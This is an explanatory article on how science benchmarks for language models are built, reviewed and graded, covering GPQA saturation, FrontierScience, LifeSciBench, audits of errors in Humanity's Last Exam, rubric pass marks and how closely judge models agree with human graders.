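# Testing frontier language models on expert-written science and laboratory tasks, and why scores fall on specialised reasoning

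## What do these tests measure, and how should a score be read?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models. Science benchmarks give language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions or tasks from physics, chemistry, biology and neighbouring fields. Until recently, most of these benchmarks looked like university exams. The best models now answer nearly all of the exam questions correctly, so scientists have begun to write tests closer to their own work, such as research problems, experimental plans and data to analyse. Models often score much lower on these tests. The meaning of a lower score depends on details that the headline percentage leaves out, starting with the required answer format.

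### Answer formats

GPQA is a graduate-level, multiple-choice science exam. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reprints a typical question on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. The question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A few lines of code can grade the answer, but blind guessing scores 25% on average, and a solver who can rule out two options averages 50% without knowing the answer.

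When a question calls for a short exact answer, the model must produce a number, a formula or a phrase instead of choosing from options, and a grader checks it against the reference answer. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this format for problems at the level of the international science olympiads. They note that the easier an answer is to verify, the less open-ended the problem can be.

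Open-ended answers run to paragraphs or pages, so graders can't check them against a single correct string. Instead, experts write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each carry points, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) usually does the marking. Some benchmarks report a mean rubric score, the average share of points that the answers earn. Others report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the answer reaches a set threshold. The same answers can score fairly well on one measure and poorly on the other.

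Agent benchmarks give a job to an agent, a model that works in steps with tools such as a code interpreter or laboratory software. The agent opens the files supplied with the task (such as data tables, papers or sequence files), runs a tool, checks the output and tries again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests research workflows in this format, as one of the company's two main science evaluations. An agent's score depends on both the model and its tools, so a clumsy interface can lower it just as scientific mistakes can.

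### The rise and retirement of GPQA

PhD-level experts wrote GPQA's questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not be enough to answer them. When the exam came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% against an expert baseline of 70%, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). GPT-4's score was closer to the result expected from guessing than to the experts' score. A human baseline is the score that qualified people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. For GPQA it is 69.7%, according to the exam's original paper, as cited in *GPQA*, documentation from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

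Most later scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that non-experts found hardest and experts agreed on most. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 77.3% on this subset, against 50.6% for GPT-4o. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions, and that o1 was the first model to outscore them. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was better at some problems that a PhD holder should be able to solve, not at everything a PhD holder can do. The subject scores support this caution, since o1 scored 92.8% in physics but only 64.7% in chemistry. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had reached 92% overall.

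GPQA still separated top models after they had passed the human experts, and it became saturated only later. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from passing the human baseline because models can all be above that baseline and still differ measurably, as o1 and GPT-5.2 did by some fifteen points. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score anyone has observed. They call it stagnation when the top models cluster at a low score, and a new kind of model may yet spread the scores out again.

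GPQA Diamond is now a good example of saturation. On 1 September 2026 Vals AI's leading scores were 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 95.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.70% for Grok 4.6. The gap between first and second place is half of one question. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which for a model at 95% on 198 questions comes to about 1.5 percentage points. The error on the difference between two such models is about 2.2 points, so with the usual 95% margin they need to be more than four points apart before the difference means much. By that rule the leader is tied with GPT-5.2, twentieth on the list at 91.67%. (The rule is probably a little too strict, since both models answer the same questions and may well miss the same ones.)

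Akhtar and colleagues turn this reasoning into an index between 0 and 1, *S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. They class 0.7 and above as high saturation, which covers 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Vals AI's top five scores give GPQA Diamond an index of about 0.97, but that figure depends on how Akhtar and colleagues treat test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions, *n*, with its square root, so 198 questions count as 14. With the full 198, the index would be about 0.64, which they class as moderate.

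The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the GPQA Diamond exam on new models, and another, Artificial Analysis (2026), dropped it from its combined index on 4 September 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still runs it. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a collection of published scores, gives Epoch AI's results as 95.8% for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October.

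Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, may also contribute to near-perfect scores. A model that has seen a GPQA question with its solution online can reproduce the answer without working it out. Test makers usually guard against this by keeping questions private. OpenAI published 160 FrontierScience questions and held back more than 500 to check for contamination, since a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test sets in its index, to 40%. Private questions help keep scores meaningful, but they may not keep a test hard for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though this is weak evidence because their sample included only four private benchmarks.

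Test settings can matter more than noise or leaked questions. The UK AI Security Institute measured GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on GPQA Diamond in December 2025, while Vals AI's archived list has it at 86.62%, about 21 points higher on the same 198 questions. The likely cause is how much reasoning each tester let the model do before answering. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.86% with extended thinking and 79.55% without it. Even so, Epoch AI compared developers' self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested.

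### Why the exams got harder

A saturated exam may not reveal large differences in how models perform on other tasks. On GPQA Diamond, two successive OpenAI models scored almost the same. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.2% in Vals AI's run, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% in OpenAI's launch table, which the software company Vellum reproduces. On Terminal-Bench-Science, they scored 22.4% and 64.6% respectively, as The Next Web (2026) reported in September.

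OpenAI cited rising GPQA scores as one reason for building FrontierScience, and criticised earlier science tests as mostly multiple-choice, already saturated or not really about science. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues more broadly that a new benchmark can no longer combine text-only tasks, easy grading, a few hours of work, and human experts who still beat the models. Giving up any of these adds to the time and money needed to make the benchmark. Tasks that go beyond text can be hard for models even when they involve no science. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the best model scored around 40%.

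Harder questions alone don't keep a test difficult for as long as its writers hope. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

### Three comparisons

The claim that models "do worse on science" can rest on a comparison of general tests with science tests, of self-contained problems with research sub-tasks, or of general-purpose models with science-trained ones. The first two compare tasks, while the third compares models and so needs different evidence.

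The gap between a model's general and science scores depends heavily on which general test is used, so a claim about that gap is hard to evaluate unless it names both tests. In September 2024 GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and 50.6% on GPQA Diamond, a gap of 37 points. For o1, OpenAI reported 90.8% and 77.3%. GPQA scores are now around 96%, so scientific subject matter lowers the best models' scores very little in a multiple-choice format. Comparisons with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, give opposite results for two models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 (7.8%) than on Terminal-Bench-Science (22.4%), while GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 (99.9%) than on Terminal-Bench-Science (64.6%).

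The comparison between self-contained problems and research sub-tasks involves only scientific tasks. A self-contained problem supplies every quantity the solver needs and has an answer that others can check. A research sub-task is a piece of a real project, and part of the difficulty is knowing which facts and considerations matter. This difference is the main dividing line between general and specialised reasoning. General reasoning works on broad or self-contained problems that supply what is needed to solve them, while specialised reasoning draws on a research field's own knowledge, evidence and judgement. GPQA is hard to classify because its topics are specialised but its problems are self-contained, which is one reason people confuse the two task comparisons.

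FrontierScience has one set of problems with exact answers and another of research tasks graded against a rubric with a pass mark. The two sets are less distinct than their labels suggest, since OpenAI describes even the research tasks as "self-contained": someone has already framed the question and put everything into text. Because the scoring method changes along with the tasks, a difference in scores between the two sets reflects both harder work and different grading.

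Comparing general-purpose models with science-trained ones requires testing both on the same tasks. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and serves many uses, while a science-trained model has had extra training on scientific material or problems. All nine models in FrontierScience's published evaluation are general-purpose. If one of them does well on olympiad problems and badly on research tasks, we learn something about the tasks, but not whether a science-trained model would have done better. OpenAI forecasts that progress will come from both better general-purpose systems and focused work on science.

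### Answering, planning and carrying out an experiment

In wet-lab work, researchers handle physical samples, for example by growing cells and measuring how they respond to a drug. In dry-lab work, they use computation or simulation, for example to search a table of gene activity for patterns. A benchmark can cover either kind of work without having the model do any of it.

One FrontierScience biology problem describes what happened to a gene's RNA after two drug treatments, and the model must identify the process that explains the result. The model is answering a question about a finished experiment in which somebody else chose the comparison, and the correct answer is a single phrase. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark whose subjects include recalling the literature and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, is closer to daily laboratory practice. However, Wang and colleagues describe it as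 relying on multiple-choice questions, so it also tests how well models answer questions.

Planning an experiment requires more of the model, which has to decide what to vary, what to measure and which controls would rule out a rival explanation. Several plans may be good, and a grader must judge from the text alone whether a plan would work.

Carrying out an experiment can raise problems that the written plan didn't cover, such as a sample that degrades or an instrument that drifts, and somebody has to notice when a step has failed. On a computer, an agent can run its own analysis and fix it if it crashes. PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate AI research papers, includes this kind of work. In a wet lab, the model needs people or robots to carry out the physical steps.

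Skill at one of these activities may not carry over to another. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on the hard subset of CritPt v2, a test of physics reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, which requires the model to complete a workflow. The change of leader is only a hint, because a ranking does not show how large the gaps are. OpenAI says FrontierScience does not assess interaction with real experimental systems, so it offers no evidence on whether skills carry over to physical experiments.

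## How do panels of scientists write and check the tasks?

FrontierScience's tasks exist only as text, so other scientists have to catch wrong reference answers by reading, with no instrument or sample to test them against. OpenAI's two science benchmarks, FrontierScience (December 2025) and LifeSciBench (June 2026), use quite different review processes. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question expert exam, give some idea of how many mistakes get through when review is light.

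### FrontierScience, from draft to release

OpenAI recruited 42 former medallists or national team coaches to write the Olympiad problems, which have short exact answers. Together, these writers had won 108 medals at international science olympiads, 45 of them gold. For the Research tasks, OpenAI recruited 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who each wrote in their own speciality. A Research task had to take at least three to five hours to solve and resemble a problem that a PhD researcher might face during a project.

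Both groups worked under rules on originality, difficulty and verifiability. A problem could start from a known idea, but the writer had to change it enough that a model couldn't just recall a published solution. Writers of Research tasks could not publish them anywhere else. Olympiad problems had to be at least as hard as international olympiad questions. They also had to supply every variable and unit the solver needs and end in one number or expression (or, in biology, a short phrase). Few biology questions end in a number, so the Olympiad set leans towards physics and chemistry. The public Research tasks are split evenly among the three subjects. To meet the verifiability rule, each has a ten-point rubric whose items a grader can check separately.

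Wang and colleagues divided the process into creation, review, resolution and revision. The writer submitted each task with a solution that would earn full marks, and another expert in the same field checked both against the rules. If the two disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or the question was dropped. Olympiad problems went through at least one independent review. Research tasks went through at least two, because they are graded with rubrics, which are a newer and less precise method. Experts in each field then read the whole set again.

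This process produced over 500 Olympiad questions and over 200 Research questions. The experts chose 100 and 60 of them, respectively, for a public "gold set", and OpenAI keeps the rest private to check for contamination. Because of this selection, the two sets may differ in quality and difficulty, so even a model that has seen neither could score differently on them. A gap between a model's public and private scores should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the gap for a model whose training ended before December 2025. If a later model's gap is much wider, contamination is the more likely explanation.

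OpenAI has not had anyone outside the panel sit the test under exam conditions, so the three to five hours per task is a design target rather than a measured time. Wang and colleagues left a human baseline to future work, noting that the questions may be so specialised that only experts in the same speciality could provide one.

### LifeSciBench and the 90% rule

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes a much larger effort in a narrower area, the life sciences. Its 750 tasks are the work of 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The team first surveyed practising scientists about the work they do most often, and sorted the answers into seven workflows, including "translation", which means connecting laboratory findings to patients.

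The tasks read like requests to a knowledgeable colleague, and 53% of them come with artifacts, the files (tables, images, sequence data) that the model must use. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Writers ran each accepted task through an average of six automated review cycles, and it also went through at least two rounds of expert review, with no cap on the number of rounds. Reviewers verified the facts, corrected the language, rejected tasks that a simple lookup could solve, and made sure that each rubric rewarded only what its question asked for.

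One of the published examples suggests that this last check is hard to apply. The task asks for the one or two most promising drug targets in a tumour sample, but the rubric gives points for naming each of five. It also gives three points for a remark about a different class of drug, which the question never mentions. A thorough answer could discuss all five targets before recommending two, but an answer that does only what the question asks loses points. This may be deliberate, since OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) explains that a response can count as incomplete if it doesn't raise an important point unprompted. But that standard is hard to reconcile with a ban on unrequested requirements.

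Each task needed either a verifiable correct answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of experts, which affects how strict the 90% threshold is. With fewer than ten experts, a single dissenter would bring agreement below 90%. If there were only two, both would have to agree, but that would be much weaker evidence than agreement among nine out of ten.

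The rule also removes questions on which good scientists disagree, which are common in research. OpenAI wants LifeSciBench to measure judgement under uncertainty, but the rule keeps only uncertain situations where experts agree about what to do. I don't see an easy way around this, since a rubric has to be based on some agreed answer.

### What 453 outside reviewers can vouch for

Once the tasks were finished, a separate group of 453 experts rated them. None had written tasks, 97% held a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years in their field. Liu and colleagues report these levels of agreement:

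| What the reviewers judged | Strongly agree | Agree overall |
|---|---|---|
| The task reflects realistic life-science work | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| It tests the right reasoning and skills | 86.4% | 98.1% |
| It has a sound basis in evidence or expert consensus | 77.1% | 96.5% |
| It is a strong evaluation task overall | 79.1% | 96.6% |

(OpenAI's announcement gives 90.4% for the first figure in the table. The other seven match.)

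The ratings are good evidence that the tasks are realistic, because someone with 12 years in the field can tell whether a request looks like one a colleague might send. They are weaker evidence that the answers are right. Confirming 25 criteria can mean opening the data files and redoing the analysis, and Liu and colleagues don't report that the reviewers solved the tasks. Strong agreement was lowest on the question about evidence, which is the one closest to correctness. The reviewers also rated no other benchmark, so it is hard to know how impressive 98% is, since they might have rated an older test nearly as highly.

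The 453 reviewers judged whether the questions cover the right material, which designers of psychological tests call content validity. Their ratings can't show that a high score predicts success in research, which is called predictive validity. Testing that would require giving several models to working laboratories and measuring whether the higher-scoring models help them achieve more. Liu and colleagues suggest such studies as future work, and OpenAI warns against reading a strong score as a direct measure of research impact.

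### Removing questions that models can already answer

Adversarial filtering means dropping or rewriting draft questions that existing models answer well. For FrontierScience, OpenAI ran the drafts through its internal models. Writers had to change any Olympiad problem that a model solved, and the team discarded or significantly modified any Research task on which a model scored highly.

Wang and colleagues warn that this probably biases the benchmark against the models that did the filtering. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 drafts, including 45 that both solve. If the team discards the 60 that A solved, A scores zero on the remaining 40, while B solves 15 of them, or 38%, although both models solved the same number of drafts. Real filtering has a less drastic effect, since writers rework some questions and a model may succeed on a second try. OpenAI doesn't name its internal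 models, so outsiders can't tell how much the filtering lowered the score of GPT-5.2, which still ranked first.

Humanity's Last Exam put models from more companies at a disadvantage. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors had to try their questions on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before submitting them. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went on to human review, and 2,500 of these ended up in the public exam. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

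Liu and colleagues do not describe filtering LifeSciBench tasks against models, and their results are consistent with no such filtering. For 148 of the 750 tasks, at least three of the five models they tested passed half the time or more. A filter as strict as the one for Humanity's Last Exam would probably have removed most of those tasks.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because its official answer is wrong, and the filter keeps both kinds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong official answer, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter then leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and human reviewers have to reduce it.

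### Audits of the answers

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam mainly checked whether questions met the guidelines, and were not expected to verify every solution in full. To estimate how many errors remained, the organisers recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions. They removed or revised the kinds of question that caused trouble, then repeated the exercise on 200 new ones. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

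FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for research, got a higher figure for chemistry and biology. It checked 321 text-only questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research supported about half of the official answers and contradicted around 30%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

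The organisers replied in their *Nature* paper that a peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, found about 18% disagreement. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted a question as disputed if even one expert dissented. They argue that single reviewers often miss something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the matter. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a better answer outside the list doesn't make the answer key wrong.

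Those are fair points, and they explain a good part of the difference. The organisers also say that outsiders may be unable to confirm some answers from the literature, because the questions draw on contributors' own experiments. This is less convincing, because even if it's true, outsiders also can't distinguish unpublished knowledge from a mistake. And 18% is still a lot. If that share of the answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 82% on those questions, and a model that scored much higher would probably have seen the answer key.

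In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several models then attempted the question, with eight samples, to flag cases where people and models strongly disagreed, and in-house experts made the final decision. They found that 668 questions needed no change. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts settled on the final versions, producing 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain".

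More than 27% of the exam may have been sound, because many of the revised questions may have had a fault only in the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and "uncertain" means that the auditors couldn't decide. The faults also differed by field. Among questions that failed the first check, 38% of the biology and medicine answers were invalid, while in physics the auditors most often couldn't tell.

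One corrected question was about a method for speeding up language models, where a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of proposals the target should accept if both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly about the method would have been marked wrong.

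The tested models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on average on questions whose statement or answer had been corrected. This suggests that many of their answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the exam. But the auditors used models to flag questions and sometimes suggest repairs, so some corrections may have moved towards the answers models tend to give. The auditors also work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The corrections don't obviously favour Qwen, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 34 points, about the same as its rivals.

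A physics audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), separates faults in the benchmark from faults in the grading. Physicists with expertise in the relevant subfield first checked whether a problem was well posed and its reference solution correct. If so, they decided whether the model had made an error or the grader had rejected a correct answer. They repaired faulty problems where they could in CritPt, a physics research benchmark, for example by adding a missing boundary condition, but excluded faulty problems from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

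The auditors labelled every case as a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. No label covers answers that were correctly marked right, so the auditors seem to have examined only answers that had been marked wrong. They would then have found points that models unfairly lost but missed points that models gained by matching a wrong answer key, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

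These error rates don't carry over directly to OpenAI's benchmarks, whose reviewers did have to check the science. But FrontierScience shares the filtering step that concentrates bad questions, and LifeSciBench has a different weakness because it uses so many criteria. With 25 criteria per task, if 99% of criteria were right and the errors fell at random, about 22% of tasks would contain at least one faulty criterion (1 − 0.99²⁵). Most such faults would change the score by only a few points, but that could decide whether a borderline answer passes.

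### Who is on the panels

The panels cover some areas of science much better than others. FrontierScience covers only physics, chemistry and biology, which leaves out Earth science and most of engineering. Its Olympiad set includes biology problems, but Wang and colleagues list only physics, chemistry and astronomy competitions for their medallists. OpenAI says in its announcement that all the Research writers hold a relevant PhD, but then includes doctoral candidates in the group.

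LifeSciBench requires industry experience, which suits a test of drug discovery but excludes biologists who have spent their whole careers in universities. The benchmark's seven domains don't include ecology or plant science, and only nine of its 750 tasks are in the scientific communication category. Humanity's Last Exam drew on a far broader group of nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, but 41% of its questions are mathematics and only 7% are chemistry.

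Humanity's Last Exam lists its contributors as authors, so readers can look them up. LifeSciBench doesn't name its paid experts, because Tacit, the single vendor that coordinated them, asked OpenAI not to. Their stated qualifications are impressive, but outsiders can't check them.

### When the developer owns the test

OpenAI built FrontierScience and LifeSciBench, and an OpenAI model came first on both when they launched. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, came first on LifeSciBench, and the benchmark's announcement ends by inviting readers to request access to it. Liu and colleagues disclose the conflict of interest and ask readers to keep it in mind.

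A developer that builds its own benchmark can influence the results without cheating. It decides which kinds of work count as important, and it may naturally choose the kinds it is already training its models to do. It also chooses which models to compare. Three of the five models in LifeSciBench's first results were OpenAI's and none were Anthropic's, so first place means less than it would among a wider range of models. OpenAI also supplied the judge model for FrontierScience.

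Private questions don't solve this problem when the developer keeps them. They protect against other companies training on the test, but OpenAI still has access to its own held-out set. Nothing suggests that it has trained on those questions, but outsiders can't check. However, OpenAI filtered FrontierScience against its own models, which probably lowered their scores and suggests that it wasn't only trying to get the highest score.

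Letting outsiders run the test is a better safeguard. Anyone can download FrontierScience's 160 public questions, try them on any model with a different judge, and look for errors in the answers. Auditors could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. The drawback is contamination. Developers of later models could have seen the questions, so the exam's organisers list models released after publication separately.

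LifeSciBench may be harder for outsiders to check. Liu and colleagues say that licensing, privacy, proprietary information and biological safety may limit what OpenAI can release. Some of these limits are sensible because a few tasks could help someone do harm. An independent organisation could hold the restricted tasks and run every developer's models on them. This would keep the questions private without leaving OpenAI in charge of the results.

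## How is an open-ended scientific answer graded?

FrontierScience's Research tasks and LifeSciBench both award points for separate parts of an answer and count the answer as a success if it earns at least 70% of the points. A language model does most of the marking in both. The published scores therefore depend on the rubric, the pass mark and the judge model as well as on the answers.

### A plasma problem and its rubric

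One FrontierScience sample problem is about waves in a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have broken free of their atoms. The plasma sits in a magnetic field, and its electrons have one temperature along the field and another across it. The solver must find the dispersion relation, the formula that connects a wave's frequency with its wavelength, for waves that travel across the field. The full formula contains an infinite sum, but the solver needs only the first two terms. The solver then recovers the simpler formula for a cold plasma and the first correction for heat.

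The rubric adds up to ten points. An answer gets one point each for the general dispersion relation, the cold-plasma formula, the heat correction and keeping only two terms of the sum. It gets two points for the plasma's dielectric function, which describes how the plasma responds to an electric field. The other four points concern whether the waves grow. An answer gets one point for the general form of the dielectric function's imaginary part, one for simplifying it to two terms, 1.5 for the condition that makes the waves unstable, and half a point for recognising that a negative imaginary part drives the instability.

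The judge model is GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. It receives the problem, the rubric and the answer, but not the expert's worked solution. Its instructions are to mark strictly but fairly, explain its reasoning on each criterion, add up the points and write the total on the last line. It must follow the rubric even if the rubric seems wrong. This stops the judge from replacing the experts' standards with its own, but any mistake in the rubric carries over into the score.

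Wang and colleagues count seven points or more as a success. An answer that is fully correct about the waves' frequency but omits their growth earns six points and fails.

The guidelines for FrontierScience's writers call for clear pass/fail conditions, but some of the published rubrics also give partial credit. One chemistry criterion gives a full point for a correct explanation and half a point for a vaguer one, so the judge has to decide how complete the explanation is.

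LifeSciBench has about 25 criteria per task. Each criterion should cover one claim, calculation or decision that a grader can mark as met or not met from the response alone. The weights vary a lot. In the tumour-sample task, noticing that there is no cluster of immune cells earns ten points, while giving one of the percentages earns a single point. The grader marks each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

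### What a pass mark does to the score

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its mean rubric score, as a fraction of the total, is *p*. Its pass rate is the chance of meeting at least seven criteria. This is the sum of C(10, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) for *k* from 7 to 10, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* criteria out of ten.

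| Chance of meeting each criterion | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 55% | 27% |
| 65% | 51% |
| 80% | 88% |

A model that improves from 50% to 65% on each criterion gains 15 points in mean rubric score and 34 points in pass rate. A large rise in pass rate can therefore come from modest improvement across many criteria, without the model learning to do anything new.

Real criteria aren't independent. In the plasma problem, someone who gets the imaginary part wrong will almost certainly get its simplification and the instability condition wrong too, so one mistake loses 3.5 points. (FrontierScience's guidelines do call for "independent" criteria, but only in the sense that a grader can assess each one separately.) If all ten criteria were always met or missed together, the pass rate would equal *p*. A model with a 50% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 50% of the time instead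 of 17%, and a model with an 80% chance would pass 80% of the time instead of 88%. Links between criteria therefore tend to raise weak models' pass rates and lower strong models'.

Differences in difficulty between tasks have a similar effect. A model that meets 90% of the criteria on half the tasks and 10% on the rest also has a mean score of 50%, but it passes about 49% of the tasks.

The June 2026 results that Liu and colleagues report for LifeSciBench differ greatly from what independent criteria would produce. The last column below shows the pass rate that each mean score would give with 25 independent, equally weighted criteria.

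| Model | Mean rubric score | Actual pass rate | Pass rate if criteria were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% | 0.1% |

All five models pass far more often than they would if success on each criterion were independent of the others, so the criteria they meet must be concentrated in particular tasks. Unequal weights probably also contribute, since a few ten-point criteria can supply most of the points an answer needs to reach 70%.

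The choice of measure also changes how big an improvement looks. GPT-Rosalind's mean score is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's in relative terms, while its pass rate is 40% higher.

On 109 of the 750 tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time but still earned at least half of the rubric points on average. OpenAI suggests that in such cases models find relevant evidence or give a plausible partial answer, but then miss a key constraint, make an incomplete calculation or fail to reach a usable decision. That may well be right, but the pass mark would produce some of these cases anyway. A model with a 60% chance of meeting each of 25 independent criteria passes only about 15% of the time, even if no single omission explains the failures. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether the lost points fall on the same few criteria each time.

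Neither a mean score nor a pass is enough for someone who wants to use the answers. A mean score of 60% could come from sound analyses that omit some caveats, or from well-written ones that recommend the wrong experiment. An answer can also pass while missing up to 30% of the points, and those points may cover an essential step.

### Do judge models agree with scientists?

FrontierScience's guidelines require human and model totals to differ by no more than half a point, a gap that can still turn a 7 into a 6.5. Wang and colleagues say that the model's judgements did not differ meaningfully from people's, but they give no agreement statistics. For LifeSciBench, outside experts re-marked a sample of responses with the same rubrics, but the main text of the paper doesn't give the results. The best available evidence on agreement between human and model graders therefore comes from other benchmarks.

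Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers deserve the same mark. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 criterion-level marks, but chance alone would have given them about 69%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the difference between observed and chance agreement by the largest difference possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two reviewers had a kappa of 0.82. The judge model agreed with one reviewer on 87.0% of the marks and with the other on 89.5%, for kappas of 0.64 and 0.69.

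Some judge models agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts and found kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 on three scores, all within the range of agreement between the experts. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two of the three judge models had kappas of about 0.60 with the experts. But the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.59, so matching them is a fairly low standard. Meeting it shows that a judge could replace one expert without making the marking much less consistent, but not that the marks are right.

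With a pass mark, these disagreements matter most for borderline answers. Suppose the pass mark is seven out of ten criteria, and a judge marks each criterion correctly 90% of the time, roughly the raw agreement in *BLUEX v2*, with independent mistakes. A perfect answer would still pass 99% of the time because it has three points to spare. An answer that meets seven criteria would pass only 58% of the time, and one that meets six would pass 20% of the time.

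Wang and colleagues expect the Research tasks to have a lower "noise ceiling" than the Olympiad problems, meaning that grading errors would keep even an ideal model further below a perfect score. They average 30 attempts at each Research question, which reduces the effect of random grading errors but doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too generous or too harsh.

Judges can be too lenient or too strict. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was slightly lenient, mostly because it credited criteria that the humans had marked as unmet. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three judge models were stricter than experts about what counted as success in research plans, though they agreed 89% to 98% of the time when the experts said that a plan failed a criterion. If a judge is equally strict with every model, the ranking may still be correct, but the absolute pass rates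 won't be. In the ten-criterion example, a more lenient judge that credited 55% of the criteria instead of 50% would raise the pass rate from 17% to 27%.

### Choosing a judge

The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also differed in how well they agreed with people. When they chose between two plans, GPT-5-Thinking had a kappa of 0.44 with the human majority and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.27. On some criteria Claude 4 Sonnet's kappa was negative, which means it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.30, lower than GPT-5-Thinking alone.

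How well a model judge agrees with people can depend more on the type of judgement than on which model is used. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models clarify vague requests in computational science, compared the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 with people's on 80 cases. The judges had kappas of 0.64 and 0.70 on one of the benchmark's two main measures, and both had 0.47 on the other.

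Half points seem to make grading less reliable. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured agreement between judges and people with a statistic that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each possible mark. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was simply met or unmet, and about 0.2 lower when partial credit was allowed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because graders who choose among three marks agree less often by chance. The result is still a reason to be wary of the FrontierScience criteria that award half a point for a vaguer explanation.

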